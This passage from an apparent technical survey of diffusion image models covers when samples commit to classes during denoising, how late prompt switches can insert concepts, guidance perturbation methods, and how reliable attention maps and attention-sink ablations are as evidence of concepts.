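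The theorem gives explicit error bounds and holds in finite dimensions. It assumes a perfect denoiser, continuous time and strongly log-concave clusters, meaning that each cluster has a single, well-rounded peak.

Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes*, study artificial data with clusters nested at many scales. In these data, speciation happens in many steps over a wide range of noise levels, with each step committing the sample to a finer cluster. They assume a perfect denoiser and use methods from statistical physics.

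*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) builds the hierarchy into each image instead. Each artificial image starts as a class symbol, which a randomly chosen rule expands into a few lower-level symbols. Further rules expand each of those, and the lowest-level symbols represent pixels. Similarly, a leopard has a head and paws, and the head has eyes and ears. An algorithm called belief propagation computes the ideal denoiser exactly on such a tree.

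Averaging over the random rules gives an approximate formula for how certainty travels up the tree. If p is the probability given to the correct symbol at one level, then with 32 symbols, two children per symbol and eight rules per symbol, the probability one level up is

p′ = (0.993p² + 0.007) / (0.75p² + 0.25)

Applying this ten times to p = 0.35 gives 0.97, so the class is nearly certain. Applying it ten times to p = 0.25 gives 0.03, which is chance for 32 classes. The threshold is p ≈ 0.29. Near this threshold, a small increase in noise makes the class unrecoverable, while certainty about the lowest-level symbols changes smoothly. The threshold exists because only a quarter of all symbol pairs are legal, so a clear symbol helps identify an uncertain neighbour. If the rules allowed too many pairs, even slight noise would make the class unrecoverable in a deep tree.

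This model predicts that details can survive a change of class, which Gaussian mixtures do not predict. Sclocchi and colleagues tested this on a U-Net trained on ImageNet without class labels. They added noise to 10,000 photographs, denoised them, and compared each result with its original using the layers of a separate image classifier. Similarity in the final, class-related layer dropped sharply about halfway through the 1,000 noise levels, while similarity in the early layers declined gradually. In one case, a car became a sofa whose armrests kept the shape of the headlights. Such a detail in an early state is therefore weak evidence about which object will appear.

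### Commitment without a separate peak

The early theories often equate a run committing to a class with the density of noisy states gaining a separate peak, or mode, for that class. Papers from 2026 treat these as two events.

*Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (Causin and Marta, 2026) also uses the two points −1 and +1. As t falls, the density of noisy states has one peak until signal and noise are equal at t = 0.5, and then splits into two. The paths of the stochastic sampler begin to spread away from 0 before this, at t ≈ 0.54, the value that Raya and Ambrogioni found. With flow matching and Euler's method, they begin to spread even earlier, at t ≈ 0.62. Near 0 the prediction is x̂0 ≈ (1 − t)x_t/t², which is larger in magnitude than x_t below that value of t, so each step pushes x_t outwards. The run tabulated earlier shows this pattern, with x_t shrinking from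 0.30 to 0.26 by t = 0.6 and later growing. The data determine the noise level at which the two peaks appear, but the level at which the paths begin to spread also depends on the sampler.

The difference matters more when the classes are unequal. Suppose 75% of the data is +1 and 25% is −1. The single early peak drifts towards +1, and a separate peak for −1 appears only at t ≈ 0.41. By then, a typical noisy version of −1 already has a 95% chance of finishing at −1, so for most runs that end there, the outcome is largely fixed before −1 has its own peak.

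Causin and Marta prove that this lopsided split, called a fold, is the normal case, and that an even split requires symmetric data. When they computed the ideal denoiser for pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the splits were folds unless they manually made the data symmetric.

Khilar measured both events in EDM, an NVIDIA image model trained on CIFAR-10. To measure commitment, Khilar paused 320 runs at each of 12 noise levels and restarted each paused state 12 times, for a total of 46,080 restarts. Whether the image would show a vehicle or an animal became fixed at about twice the noise level at which the type of animal did. To locate the peaks, Khilar tracked when a classifier's scores for two classes split into two groups. The two methods put pairs of classes in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88. But compressing the classifier's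 scores with a tanh function moved the apparent split by a median factor of 4.5 in noise level, so the step at which the scores split does not show when a run committed.

### A test inside a diffusion transformer

The experiments so far used convolutional networks. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (Albrychiewicz, Valiente and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to DiT-XL/2, the 28-layer transformer that generates ImageNet pictures from a class label. It builds on *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026), by three of the same researchers, which predicts that when two diffusion processes influence each other, what they have in common becomes fixed at a different time from what differs between them. The synchronization gap is the interval between those two times. In the transformer study, the term means the interval between the times when coarse and fine differences become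 fixed.

The experiment runs two copies of a generation side by side from partly shared noise. At every layer, each copy attends to its own tokens and, with strength g, to the other's:

output = (own attention + g · attention to the other copy) / (1 + g)

The researchers set g to 0 after a chosen step, so the copies finish independently. An image classifier measures how similar the two pictures are. The longer the copies stay coupled, the more similar the pictures become, and the midpoint of this rise serves as the speciation time. Each run has 100 steps, and each curve uses 32 pairs.

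| Coupling g | Midpoint (step) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.6 | 50.0 to 96.6 |
| 0.3 | 48.0 | 33.7 to 85.3 |
| 0.5 | 46.3 | 31.6 to 82.6 |
| 0.7 | 45.6 | 35.0 to 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 35.8 to 56.0 |
| 1.0 | 44.2 | 35.6 to 58.8 |

The midpoints fall with stronger coupling, as the theory predicts, but the intervals overlap so widely that the trend is uncertain. The difference between coarse and fine structure is clearer. At medium and strong coupling, the copies needed 39 to 41 more steps of coupling to agree on fine detail than on coarse structure.

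Albrychiewicz and colleagues kept g constant for the whole run and recorded the difference between the copies' activations to see where in the network the gap arises. They compared the directions in which the copies differed most at the first step with directions in which they differed less. Without coupling, the two groups behaved alike through most of the network and separated in roughly the last five layers. At g = 0.3, the separation had almost vanished. The theory's main term shrinks by the factor (1 − g)/(1 + g), which is still 0.54 at that value, so the separation shrank more than that factor alone implies.

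The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the model resolves the ambiguity in its final layers. The researchers coupled all the layers at once, so they did not test whether the last five cause the commitment or merely display it. The strong and weak directions inside the network also do not necessarily correspond to coarse and fine structure in the picture.

The experiment also measured only agreement within a class, not the choice between classes, because both copies always had the same ImageNet label (the researchers report similar behaviour for another label). A text prompt narrows the options in the same way, since asking for a fox leaves open only which fox appears and where. The researchers did not measure the strength of each layer's contribution to denoising, a quantity in their equations, so the experiment tests the predicted order of events in one model but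 not the formula ½ log Λ.

### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

Biroli and colleagues also calculate when an ideal denoiser would start to copy a training image. For n images in d dimensions, with variance σ² around each cluster centre, a run locks onto a single training image at

t_C = ½ log(1 + σ² / (n^(2/d) − 1))

With a million images in the 1,024-dimensional example, t_C ≈ 1.81, or t ≈ 0.86. With the ideal network, a sample would become tied to a cluster around t = 0.94 and to a particular training image soon afterwards. Delaying the second step by adding data would take a number of images that grows exponentially with the dimension.

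Biroli and colleagues warned that the smoothness that mostly keeps trained networks from copying their training data could also disrupt the speciation stage, producing realistic images in the wrong class proportions. Khilar found wrong proportions in EDM. After Khilar reweighted the training data to match how often the model produced each class, the model's commitment matched the data's about as closely as two halves of the data matched each other. The sampler caused part of the imbalance, since a coarse 256-step version roughly doubled it. DDPM, an older model, also committed to a class at a noise level about 20% too low.

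Causin and Marta show that, near a split, only the part of a network's error that points along the line between the emerging outcomes shifts the split to first order. Some small networks they trained on Fashion-MNIST never separated the two classes, even though their total error was small.

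## Changing the prompt or guidance partway through generation

The restart experiments on commitment keep the prompt constant and vary the noise. To find out when a new prompt can no longer alter a concept, researchers have to change the prompt during a run. This is easy because the sampler passes the prompt to the network at every step. For example, a run can begin with "a photo of a park", switch to "a photo of a horse in a park" after twenty steps, and continue from the same latent.

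*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) concluded that the prompt acts mainly in the first part of denoising, when the overall shape forms. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) switched prompts partway through denoising in a U-Net model to merge two ideas into one picture. For prompts that produce dissimilar images, switching too early could erase nearly all of the first idea, and switching too late could leave out much of the second. The best step at which to switch depended heavily on the pair of prompts.

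### Prompt-Conditioned Intervention

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turned the switch into a measurement:

1. Write a base prompt without the concept, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and a concept prompt that adds it, such as "a realistic photo of an old person".
2. Draw starting noise, generate the whole image from the base prompt, and discard the seed if the concept appears anyway.
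3. Start again from the accepted noise and denoise with the base prompt as far as step t_s.
4. Continue from that latent to the end with the concept prompt.
5. Give the finished image to Qwen-VL-3B, a vision-language model, and ask whether the concept is there.

The second step matters because models add things the prompt doesn't mention. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD 2.1) often draws mountains when the prompt only asks for a landscape. When too few seeds pass, Sammani and colleagues also use negative guidance to steer the base run away from the concept. This could make some concepts look harder to insert than they are, because the latent moves away from them before the switch.

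Concept Insertion Success (CIS) is the share of seeds for which the answer is yes:

CIS(t_s) = (images that show the concept) / (all seeds)

Sammani and colleagues use 100 seeds and test a switch at each step, so one curve for a 50-step model takes about 5,000 finished images. They plot CIS against τ, the fraction of steps remaining, which falls evenly from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last. At τ = 0.6, 40% of the steps are done. τ is not the same as the noise level t.

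The crossing time τ50 is the smallest τ at which CIS reaches 50%, which is the latest point at which a switch still works for half the seeds. τ70 is defined the same way for 70%. A larger crossing time means that the concept can no longer be inserted from an earlier point in the run, and a small gap between τ50 and τ70 means that insertion fails abruptly.

### The order in which concepts stop being insertable

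The study covers about 800 concept descriptions, with each concept placed in eight contexts. It uses two U-Nets (SD 2.1 and SDXL) and three diffusion transformers (PixArt-α, SD3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev]). In all five, style, time of day, weather, season and colour have to be added to the prompt early. Age and gender can be added until about the middle of the run. Among the human attributes, accessories such as glasses can usually be added latest.

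| Model | Accessories, τ50 | Accessories, τ70 |
|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| SD3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

For SD3.5, this means switching after 19 of 50 steps adds the accessory in 70% of images, and switching after 23 or 24 steps adds it in half. Physical traits in the same model reach their 50% crossing earlier, at 0.69, after 15 or 16 steps.

The order broadly fits the theory of commitment, in which distinctions that shift many values together become fixed at the highest noise levels. Snow changes most of a street scene, while glasses change a few image tokens. Ethnicity is harder to explain this way because, in SD 2.1 and SDXL, it can be added later in generation than age and gender.

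Category averages also hide large effects of context, which Sammani and colleagues examined in SDXL. A cat can be added to a living room later in generation than a horse can. Medical scrubs can be added later in a hospital scene than in a street scene, and the reverse is true for a suit. A baby can be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, while a teenager can be added later at the bus stop. Their explanation is that concepts unusual for their setting lock in earlier.

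The definition of the crossing time could explain part of this pattern. Every failure to draw the concept lowers CIS, whatever the cause. Suppose two concepts lose insertability at the same rate, with CIS falling in proportion to τ, but when the prompt names them from the start, one appears in all images and the other in only 70%. CIS then crosses 50% at τ = 0.50 for the first and τ = 0.71 for the second. A horse in a living room could therefore appear to lock in early simply because the model often fails to draw one. Dividing each concept's CIS curve by its value at τ = 1 would remove this effect.

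### Removing a concept instead of adding it

Insertion tests whether the absence of a concept is fixed. Sammani and colleagues also reverse the switch to test whether its presence is fixed. They start with the concept prompt, switch to the base prompt at t_s, and check whether the concept remains. They call this measure Concept Deletion Success, although a high value in their curves means that the concept survived.

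In SD 2.1 and SDXL, removing a concept from the prompt stops working considerably earlier in the run than inserting one. The timing varies with the concept and the prompt, and pairs of opposites such as night and morning behave differently from concepts that are simply present or absent. Sammani and colleagues rely on insertion because they found removal less stable and harder to interpret. They suggest that starting with the concept primes the model towards it.

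The wording of the prompts may also explain the difference between insertion and deletion. Inserting "old" specifies a change, but deleting it leaves "a photo of a person", which doesn't specify an age. A latent that already looks like an old man still fits that prompt, so nothing pushes it toward a younger face. Replacing "old" with "young" would be a stricter test.

The two measures together show that a concept need not have a single lock-in time. A run may include a stretch in which a concept can still be added, even though it would stay if it were already there.

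### Choosing a step for editing

The insertion curves also suggest when to switch prompts to edit a generated image. Switching early produces a strong edit but a different picture, while switching late preserves the picture but may lose the edit. Sammani and colleagues tested this on 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each, or 1,760 images. They compared prompt switching with NTI+P2P and Stable Flow, two editing methods that work on the model's internals. They used CLIP to measure similarity to the original image, match to the new prompt, and whether the image changed in the direction implied by the prompt change.

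| Method | Similarity to original | Match to new prompt | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| Switch at τ30 | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at τ50 | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at τ70 | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at τ90 | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

Sammani and colleagues recommend switching between τ50 and τ70. At τ50, the method beats both alternatives on all three scores. At τ70, it makes stronger edits but preserves less of the original than NTI+P2P does. The method needs no training and no access to the network's internals, but it does require measuring the curve first.

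### What a failed insertion means

The editing scores also show that a late switch changes less of the picture overall. A concept might therefore fail to appear because earlier steps had already ruled it out, or because too little denoising remained for the new prompt to have much effect.

The sampler's update rule helps distinguish these explanations. After a switch at time t_s, the finished latent is x_(t_s) minus the sum of the remaining steps. Each step is a velocity multiplied by a step size Δ, and the step sizes add up to t_s. If the old and new prompts give velocities that differ by a similar amount throughout, a switch at t = 0.9 can move the result nine times as far as one at t = 0.1. Splitting the remaining time into more steps would hardly increase the effect, because the step sizes would still add up to t_s.

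An ideal network could follow a new prompt however late the switch came. In a simple example, each image is a single number, the old prompt always gives −1, and the new one always gives +1. At t = 0.1, a typical latent under the old prompt is −0.9. After the switch, the ideal prediction x̂0 is +1, so the velocity is (−0.9 − 1)/0.1 = −19, and the run ends at +1. But a training example with x0 = +1 and x_t = −0.9 at t = 0.1 would need noise of −18, which is 18 standard deviations from the mean, so training never includes one. A late failure therefore reflects how a trained network handles an unfamiliar combination of latent and prompt, and does not show that the new concept is unreachable from that latent.

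Guidance changes the limit too. At the moment of the switch, the guided velocity changes by

s · (v_new − v_old)

because the unprompted part is the same before and after. Doubling the guidance scale s doubles the initial push towards the new concept. If a stronger push made a failed concept appear, the original failure would say more about the strength of the prompt than about the state of the picture.

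Experiments on FLUX.1 [dev] show that the effect of a prompt change also depends on the image formed so far. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2026) switched prompts during 50-step runs. Objects named only after the first few steps tended to be missing or to come out small, because the layout had left little space for them. A snowman introduced at step 5 was already smaller than one introduced at the start. Introducing the full prompt at step 14 changed only fine details.

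To draw a lion doing a handstand, Huberman and colleagues start with a placeholder subject. They prompt for a man doing a handstand in steps 1–4, a man in a lion costume in steps 5–6, and a lion from step 7 onwards. The lion keeps the man's pose. The placeholder has to suit the intended layout. When they started with a rat in place of a flying bat, the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings. On a set of 100 difficult prompts, using a language model to choose such sequences raised prompt alignment, as scored by GPT-4o, from 44.3 to 62.1 on a scale of 20 to 100. Moving the prompt switches by up to two steps lowered the score only to 58.5.

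These results suggest that space, pose and identity can become fixed at different times. Asking whether the image contains a horse tests all three at once. At a given step, changing the prompt might fail to add a horse to an empty park but still turn a cow into a horse, so the insertion time for "horse" is not necessarily when the animal's identity becomes fixed.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptWeaver*, measured the effect of a word more directly in Wan2.2, which they used for both images and video. They ran the network twice on the same latent, with and without one concept's token, and took the difference:

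Δv = v(x_t, t, full prompt) − v(x_t, t, prompt without the concept)

"Riding a bike" had its strongest influence from the early to the middle steps. "Panda" and "glasses" had weak, diffuse effects at first, peaked sharply in the right part of the image around the middle steps, and had little effect later. This method needs no judge, and its results support the same broad order, with layout before objects.

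However, the two methods measure different things. Insertion success at a given step depends on the new prompt's total effect from that step onward, so it can be high before the word's influence peaks. We expect insertion success to fall most steeply around the peak, when each step of delay loses the most influence. Another possible cause of the weak late effect in Wan2.2 is that the glasses have already formed, so further conditioning on the word changes little.

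A prompt change can still affect the result after the early steps. *PromptSMC* (Lian, Zhao and Schön, 2026) runs four generations at a time and, every five steps between steps 10 and 40 of 50, copies the more promising ones. Identical copies would develop identically under a deterministic sampler, so a language model rewords the prompt for the duplicates while trying to keep its meaning. On GenEval, a test of counts, colours and positions, the score for FLUX.1 [dev] rose from 0.65 for ordinary generation to 0.70 with selection alone and 0.77 with rewording as well. SD3 and Z-Image also improved. The overall scores combine rewordings from many steps, so they do not show how late a rewording can still help.

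### Comparing models at equal noise levels

Sammani and colleagues conclude that SD3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev], which use rectified flow (flow matching on the straight path), fix concepts earlier and more abruptly than SD 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-α. Architecture alone does not explain this grouping, because PixArt-α is also a transformer but uses an older noising scheme. The results hold when the judge, number of seeds or wording changes, but those checks do not address the noise schedule.

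The comparison is not at equal noise levels, because τ counts steps. To convert it for Stable Diffusion, we can use the noise schedule that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, set out. Each of its 1,000 levels n adds noise with variance β, which rises from 0.00085 to 0.012. With ᾱ as the product of (1 − β) over all levels up to n, matching the ratio of signal to noise gives

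√ᾱ / √(1 − ᾱ) = (1 − t)/t

Halfway through the levels, ᾱ is about 0.28, which corresponds to t ≈ 0.62. SD3.5 uses a different schedule, which *NoiseShift* (2025) describes as fixed and non-linear, while it describes that of FLUX.1 [dev] as dependent on image size. The table converts the crossings for accessories. It assumes the Stable Diffusion schedule for SDXL and, for SD3.5, the shift t = 3τ/(1 + 2τ), which Esser and colleagues use at 1024×1024.

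| Model | τ50 | Equivalent t | τ70 | Equivalent t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Converting steps to noise levels nearly doubles the gap between SDXL and SD3.5 at the 50% crossing. A shifted schedule keeps the latent noisy for longer, so if both models fixed accessories at the same noise level, SD3.5 would do so at a later step. Sammani and colleagues found that it does so at an earlier one. On these assumptions, the schedule hides part of the difference between the models.

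That conclusion depends on the shift. Without one, SD3.5's crossings would be t = 0.53 and 0.62, almost the same as SDXL's, and the difference for accessories would disappear. Plotting insertion success against the noise level used at each step would show whether the conclusion holds. The models also ran with their own guidance settings, which affect how strongly a new prompt changes the image, and they differ in training data and text encoders. The accessory figures alone are therefore not enough to attribute the gap to rectified flow.

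Lin and colleagues also found a flaw in Stable Diffusion's noise schedule that could affect scene-wide concepts. The noisiest training level still contains 6.8% of the clean signal, equivalent to t ≈ 0.94, and the network learns to estimate the image's average brightness from it. Generation starts from pure noise with an average near zero, which the network treats as medium brightness. In SD 2.1, the starting noise therefore limits how dark a night scene can be before the prompt has any effect. This flaw may partly explain why time of day is fixed early in that model.

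### Changing the guidance at a single step

Liu, Wang and Cui (2026), in *Interpretable Concept Evolution Flow in Diffusion Models*, keep the prompt fixed and disturb classifier-free guidance. Their method, EvolutionFlow, sets the unprompted noise prediction to zero at one step and then lets sampling continue normally. Repeating this for each step gives one finished image per step, and these images are much easier to read than decoded noisy latents.

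For a model that predicts noise, the guidance rule can be written as

ε_guided = s · ε_prompt − (s − 1) · ε_empty

Setting ε_empty to zero leaves s · ε_prompt. Liu and colleagues reason that guidance normally suppresses generic structure the model would draw without a prompt, and that removing the negative term for one step exposes it. They use CLIP to measure how well each finished image matches the prompt, and Grounded-SAM2, a tool that locates named objects, to find traces of individual concepts. They report a consistent order from coarse to fine, as well as transient concepts, which appear in the images for some disturbed steps and not for others. Their illustrated example uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "a photo of apple pie, a type of food".

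The disturbance also changes the size of the noise estimate. Suppose s = 7.5 and, for one number in the latent, the prompted prediction is 1.0 and the unprompted one is 0.9. The normal guided value is 7.5 − 5.85 = 1.65, while the disturbed value is 7.5, so the sampler removes more than four times the usual amount of estimated noise at that step. Some of the visible change may come from this overshoot rather than from exposed structure. Scaling up the normal guided prediction to the same size would be a useful control.

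Prompt switching keeps the new condition until the end and tests whether a chosen concept can still enter the image. EvolutionFlow disturbs a single step without targeting a concept, then shows the image that the remaining steps produce. It therefore measures how sensitive the image is to each step. If disturbing step 10 changes the crust of a pie, the crust depends on step 10, but it could still change at step 30. Each image also comes from a different run, so a concept that appears briefly in the series may never have existed in the undisturbed run.

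The method does not carry over directly to current diffusion transformers. FLUX.1 [dev] has guidance built into a single pass, so there is no separate unprompted prediction to remove. SD3.5 does make a separate unprompted prediction, but it predicts velocity rather than noise. Setting that velocity to zero would be a different intervention, because a noise prediction of zero corresponds to a velocity of v_empty = −x_t/(1 − t).

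## Attention maps as evidence of concepts

Switching the prompt shows how late a word can still change the picture, but not which part of the picture the model links to that word. Attention weights seem to show this directly. In a cross-attention model, each word of the prompt has a weight between 0 and 1 at every image position, so the weights for "fox" form a heat map over the image.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, built such maps for Stable Diffusion 2.0, a U-Net. Each layer has several heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. For each head, the weights are

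F = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. DAAM enlarges the weights for one word to the size of the image and adds them up over all heads, layers and steps. Keeping only the pixels above a set fraction of the map's maximum turns the heat map into an outline.

To test the outlines, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from everyday captions and traced the objects by hand. The usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area two outlines share by the total area they cover. DAAM scored 64.8 out of 100 on common object categories. Marking the whole image as the object scored 20.4, and Mask2Former, a network trained to outline objects, scored 84.0. Human raters judged the maps about "good" for verbs and adjectives and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs.

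A DAAM map sums attention over all denoising steps, so it cannot show when a word influenced the image. It also sums over all heads, which mixes heads that respond to a concept with heads that do not. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only the heads relevant to the concept.

### Why joint attention needs a different procedure

Cross-attention uses the same encoded words in every layer, so a researcher can compute a map for a word outside the prompt without changing the image.

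Under joint attention, each block updates the text vectors, so a new word has no vector at block 10 unless it has already passed through the first nine blocks. Adding the word to the prompt would produce that vector but would also change the image. The softmax also covers text and image tokens together, so each word shares the total attention weight with thousands of image tokens.

### How ConceptAttention works

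Helbling and colleagues solve this with extra tokens that read from the image but that the image cannot read. Their method, ConceptAttention, works as follows:

1. The user lists concepts, such as "fox", "sofa" and "background", each a single token. The T5 text encoder gives each one a starting vector.
2. In each double-stream block, the weights that normally process the prompt turn the concept vectors into queries q_c, keys k_c and values v_c.
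3. The concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another. With k_x and v_x as the image's keys and values, and square brackets joining two lists, their output is o_c = softmax(q_c[k_x, k_c]ᵀ)[v_x, v_c].
4. The image and prompt tokens attend only to each other, as in the unmodified model, so the picture stays the same.
5. The block updates the concept vectors with o_c and the prompt's MLP, then passes them to the next block.

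The map comes from the attention outputs. For each image token, the method takes the dot product of its output o_x with every concept's output, and a softmax turns the results into shares:

φ = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

Suppose each output has only two numbers. An image token on the fox's ear has the output (1.2, 0.2), "fox" has (2, 0) and "sofa" has (0, 2). The image token's dot products with these are 2.4 and 0.4, and the softmax gives 0.88 for "fox" and 0.12 for "sofa". Repeating this for every image token and averaging over blocks gives one map per concept.

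Each concept's score depends on which other concepts are in the list. If the user adds "dog", with the output (1.8, 0.2), its dot product is 2.2 and the score for "fox" drops to 0.51, although the picture has not changed. In the real method, the new token would also change the other concepts' outputs, because concept tokens attend to one another.

### How accurately the maps locate objects

Helbling and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using FLUX.1 [schnell]. They encoded each photograph as a latent, added noise up to timestep 500 of 1,000 (t ≈ 0.5), and ran the network on the result. They averaged the maps from the last 10 double-stream blocks. (They count 18 such blocks in the model, one fewer than the table of architectures above.)

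ImageNet-Segmentation contains 4,276 photographs, mostly of one central object. One PascalVOC test used 930 photographs with a single class of object, and a separate test used 1,449 photographs, including scenes with several classes. For the single-object tests, the list of concepts contained the correct class and a few fixed background words, such as "grass" and "sky". The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

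| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw attention weights | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Attention maps | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

DINO, an image network trained without labels, performs nearly as well on ImageNet-Segmentation, but it cannot take a text query. The clearest gain is on scenes with several classes, where a method has to distinguish objects from each other as well as from the background.

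An ablation, which removes or replaces one component at a time, suggests that the attention outputs account for much of the gain. On ImageNet-Segmentation, comparing concept and image tokens by their outputs scored 71.0, by raw attention weights 59.9, and by value vectors 29.7. A raw weight measures how much information flows from one token to another, while an output vector contains the information a token has received. The outputs for "fox" and a patch of fur may therefore match because they contain similar information, even if the two tokens barely attend to each other. The score fell to 62.0 when the concept tokens could not attend to one another.

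Later blocks gave better maps than earlier ones. The best maps came from the middle to later part of the noise schedule, and some noise worked better than none. Helbling and colleagues added noise to a complete photograph, so the experiment measures how readable an existing object is at each noise level and does not show that concepts become fixed around t = 0.5.

The list of concepts also affects segmentation scores. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) retested ConceptAttention on FLUX.1 [schnell] with many more concepts listed at once. They then averaged each concept's map over different subsets of the other concepts, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. This raised the mIoU from 64.5 to 76.8 on PascalVOC images with one object, and from 47.6 to 55.3 on images with several. A ConceptAttention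 map is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it also gives the full list of concepts.

### Why an accurate map does not show a cause

The photographs in these tests were not generated from prompts, so the maps cannot show that a prompt word caused anything in them. The method also prevents the concept tokens from affecting the image. If "fox" gets an accurate map, information about the fox can be read from the image tokens. As with a decoded prediction, this does not show where the information came from.

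DAAM uses attention that feeds into the image, but a word's contribution also depends on its value vector, which the layer multiplies by the attention weight. A word with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a word with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.2. The heat map would rank the first word higher, even though the second adds the larger vector. Later layers may also cancel what either word added.

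An attention map for "sheep" can trace a dog almost as well as a map for "dog" does. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, made DAAM maps on ImageNet-Segmentation for the class in each photograph and for an absent class. With Stable Diffusion 2, the mIoU was 65.7 for present classes and 59.5 for absent ones.

Their explanation is that text vectors for different concepts point in partly the same direction. If a_A and a_B are the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", each of length 1, with an angle θ between them, then

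a_B = cos θ · a_A + (a part at right angles to a_A)

If a map V depends linearly on the text vector, it follows that

V_B = cos θ · V_A + (a map from the remaining part)

so the "sheep" map contains a fainter copy of the "dog" map. Among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average cosine was 0.59. The linear assumption is only approximate for DAAM because of its softmax. Removing the shared directions from the keys barely changed the outlines, lowering the score for absent classes by 0.5 points and raising that for present ones by 0.6, so overlap between text vectors may explain only part of the problem.

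A map's strength is more informative than its outline. Before any correction, average strength separated present from absent classes with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Segmentation scores do not reflect this difference because they depend only on the shape left after thresholding.

The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On the same benchmark, Helbling and colleagues report an mIoU of 47.6 for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2, while Bilgiç and colleagues report 65.7. That gap is larger than ConceptAttention's lead over most competing methods.

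### Removing the most attended tokens

An ablation tests a token's influence directly by blocking the token and comparing the finished image with the original. This test is well suited to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning seems to warrant. One explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token holds useful information.

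Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 by averaging the attention that each token j receives from all N tokens:

m_j = (1/N) Σ_i A_ij

In block 12, the most attended token received about 9.5% of all attention on average, compared with about 0.02% if all tokens had received equal shares. Almost all the attention sinks were text tokens. At every step, Wu and Summa found the top token for each head and set its weight to nearly zero.

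Over 553 prompts from GenEval, this changed the CLIP score by −0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Evaluation with a separate model that answers questions about images also showed no loss. But in a comparison on 64 prompts, masking the most attended token in block 12 changed the image by 0.347 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, compared with 0.053 for a random token.

Blocking any token might disturb the picture, so the result would be hard to interpret without the random control. The large visible change might also look like evidence that the sink carried the prompt's meaning if there were no CLIP score. One limit of the result is that when Wu and Summa removed 10 or more tokens, a model of human preference gave lower scores than when they removed the same number at random. They also note that their scores could miss small errors of composition.

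The top token's share of attention was largest in the early, noisy steps, yet masking that token only during those steps did not harm the match to the prompt. Heavy attention to a token at an early step is therefore weak evidence that the model is fixing a concept at that step.

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports attention sinks in FLUX.1 [dev] at an early text position, at the last text position before the image tokens, and in the bottom-left corner of the image. As denoising went on, the share of sinks among image tokens rose from 41% to 50%. Removing those three tokens throughout lowered the GenEval score from 67.1 to 64.8 but raised the score on DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts, from 83.7 to 84.2. A corner that stands out in a FLUX.1 attention map may therefore reflect its position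 in the image grid rather than anything in the scene.

### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image's text encoder is a chat model, so the software wraps each prompt in a fixed template and keeps the same five template tokens after the user's words: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that image tokens attend heavily to these five tokens.

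For the prompt "An apple", image tokens gave 23% of their attention to the five template tokens and 2% to the two prompt tokens. The rest went to other image tokens. The table gives averages for larger sets of prompts. Its third column is the template's share of the attention that goes to text, and the last column compares an average template token with an average prompt token.

| Model and prompts | Prompt tokens | Template share of attention to text | Ratio per token |
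|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 |
| Qwen-Image, DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 |
| FLUX.2, GenEval | 8.1 | 92% | 3.3 |
| Krea-2-Turbo, GenEval | 7.9 | 67% | 3.1 |

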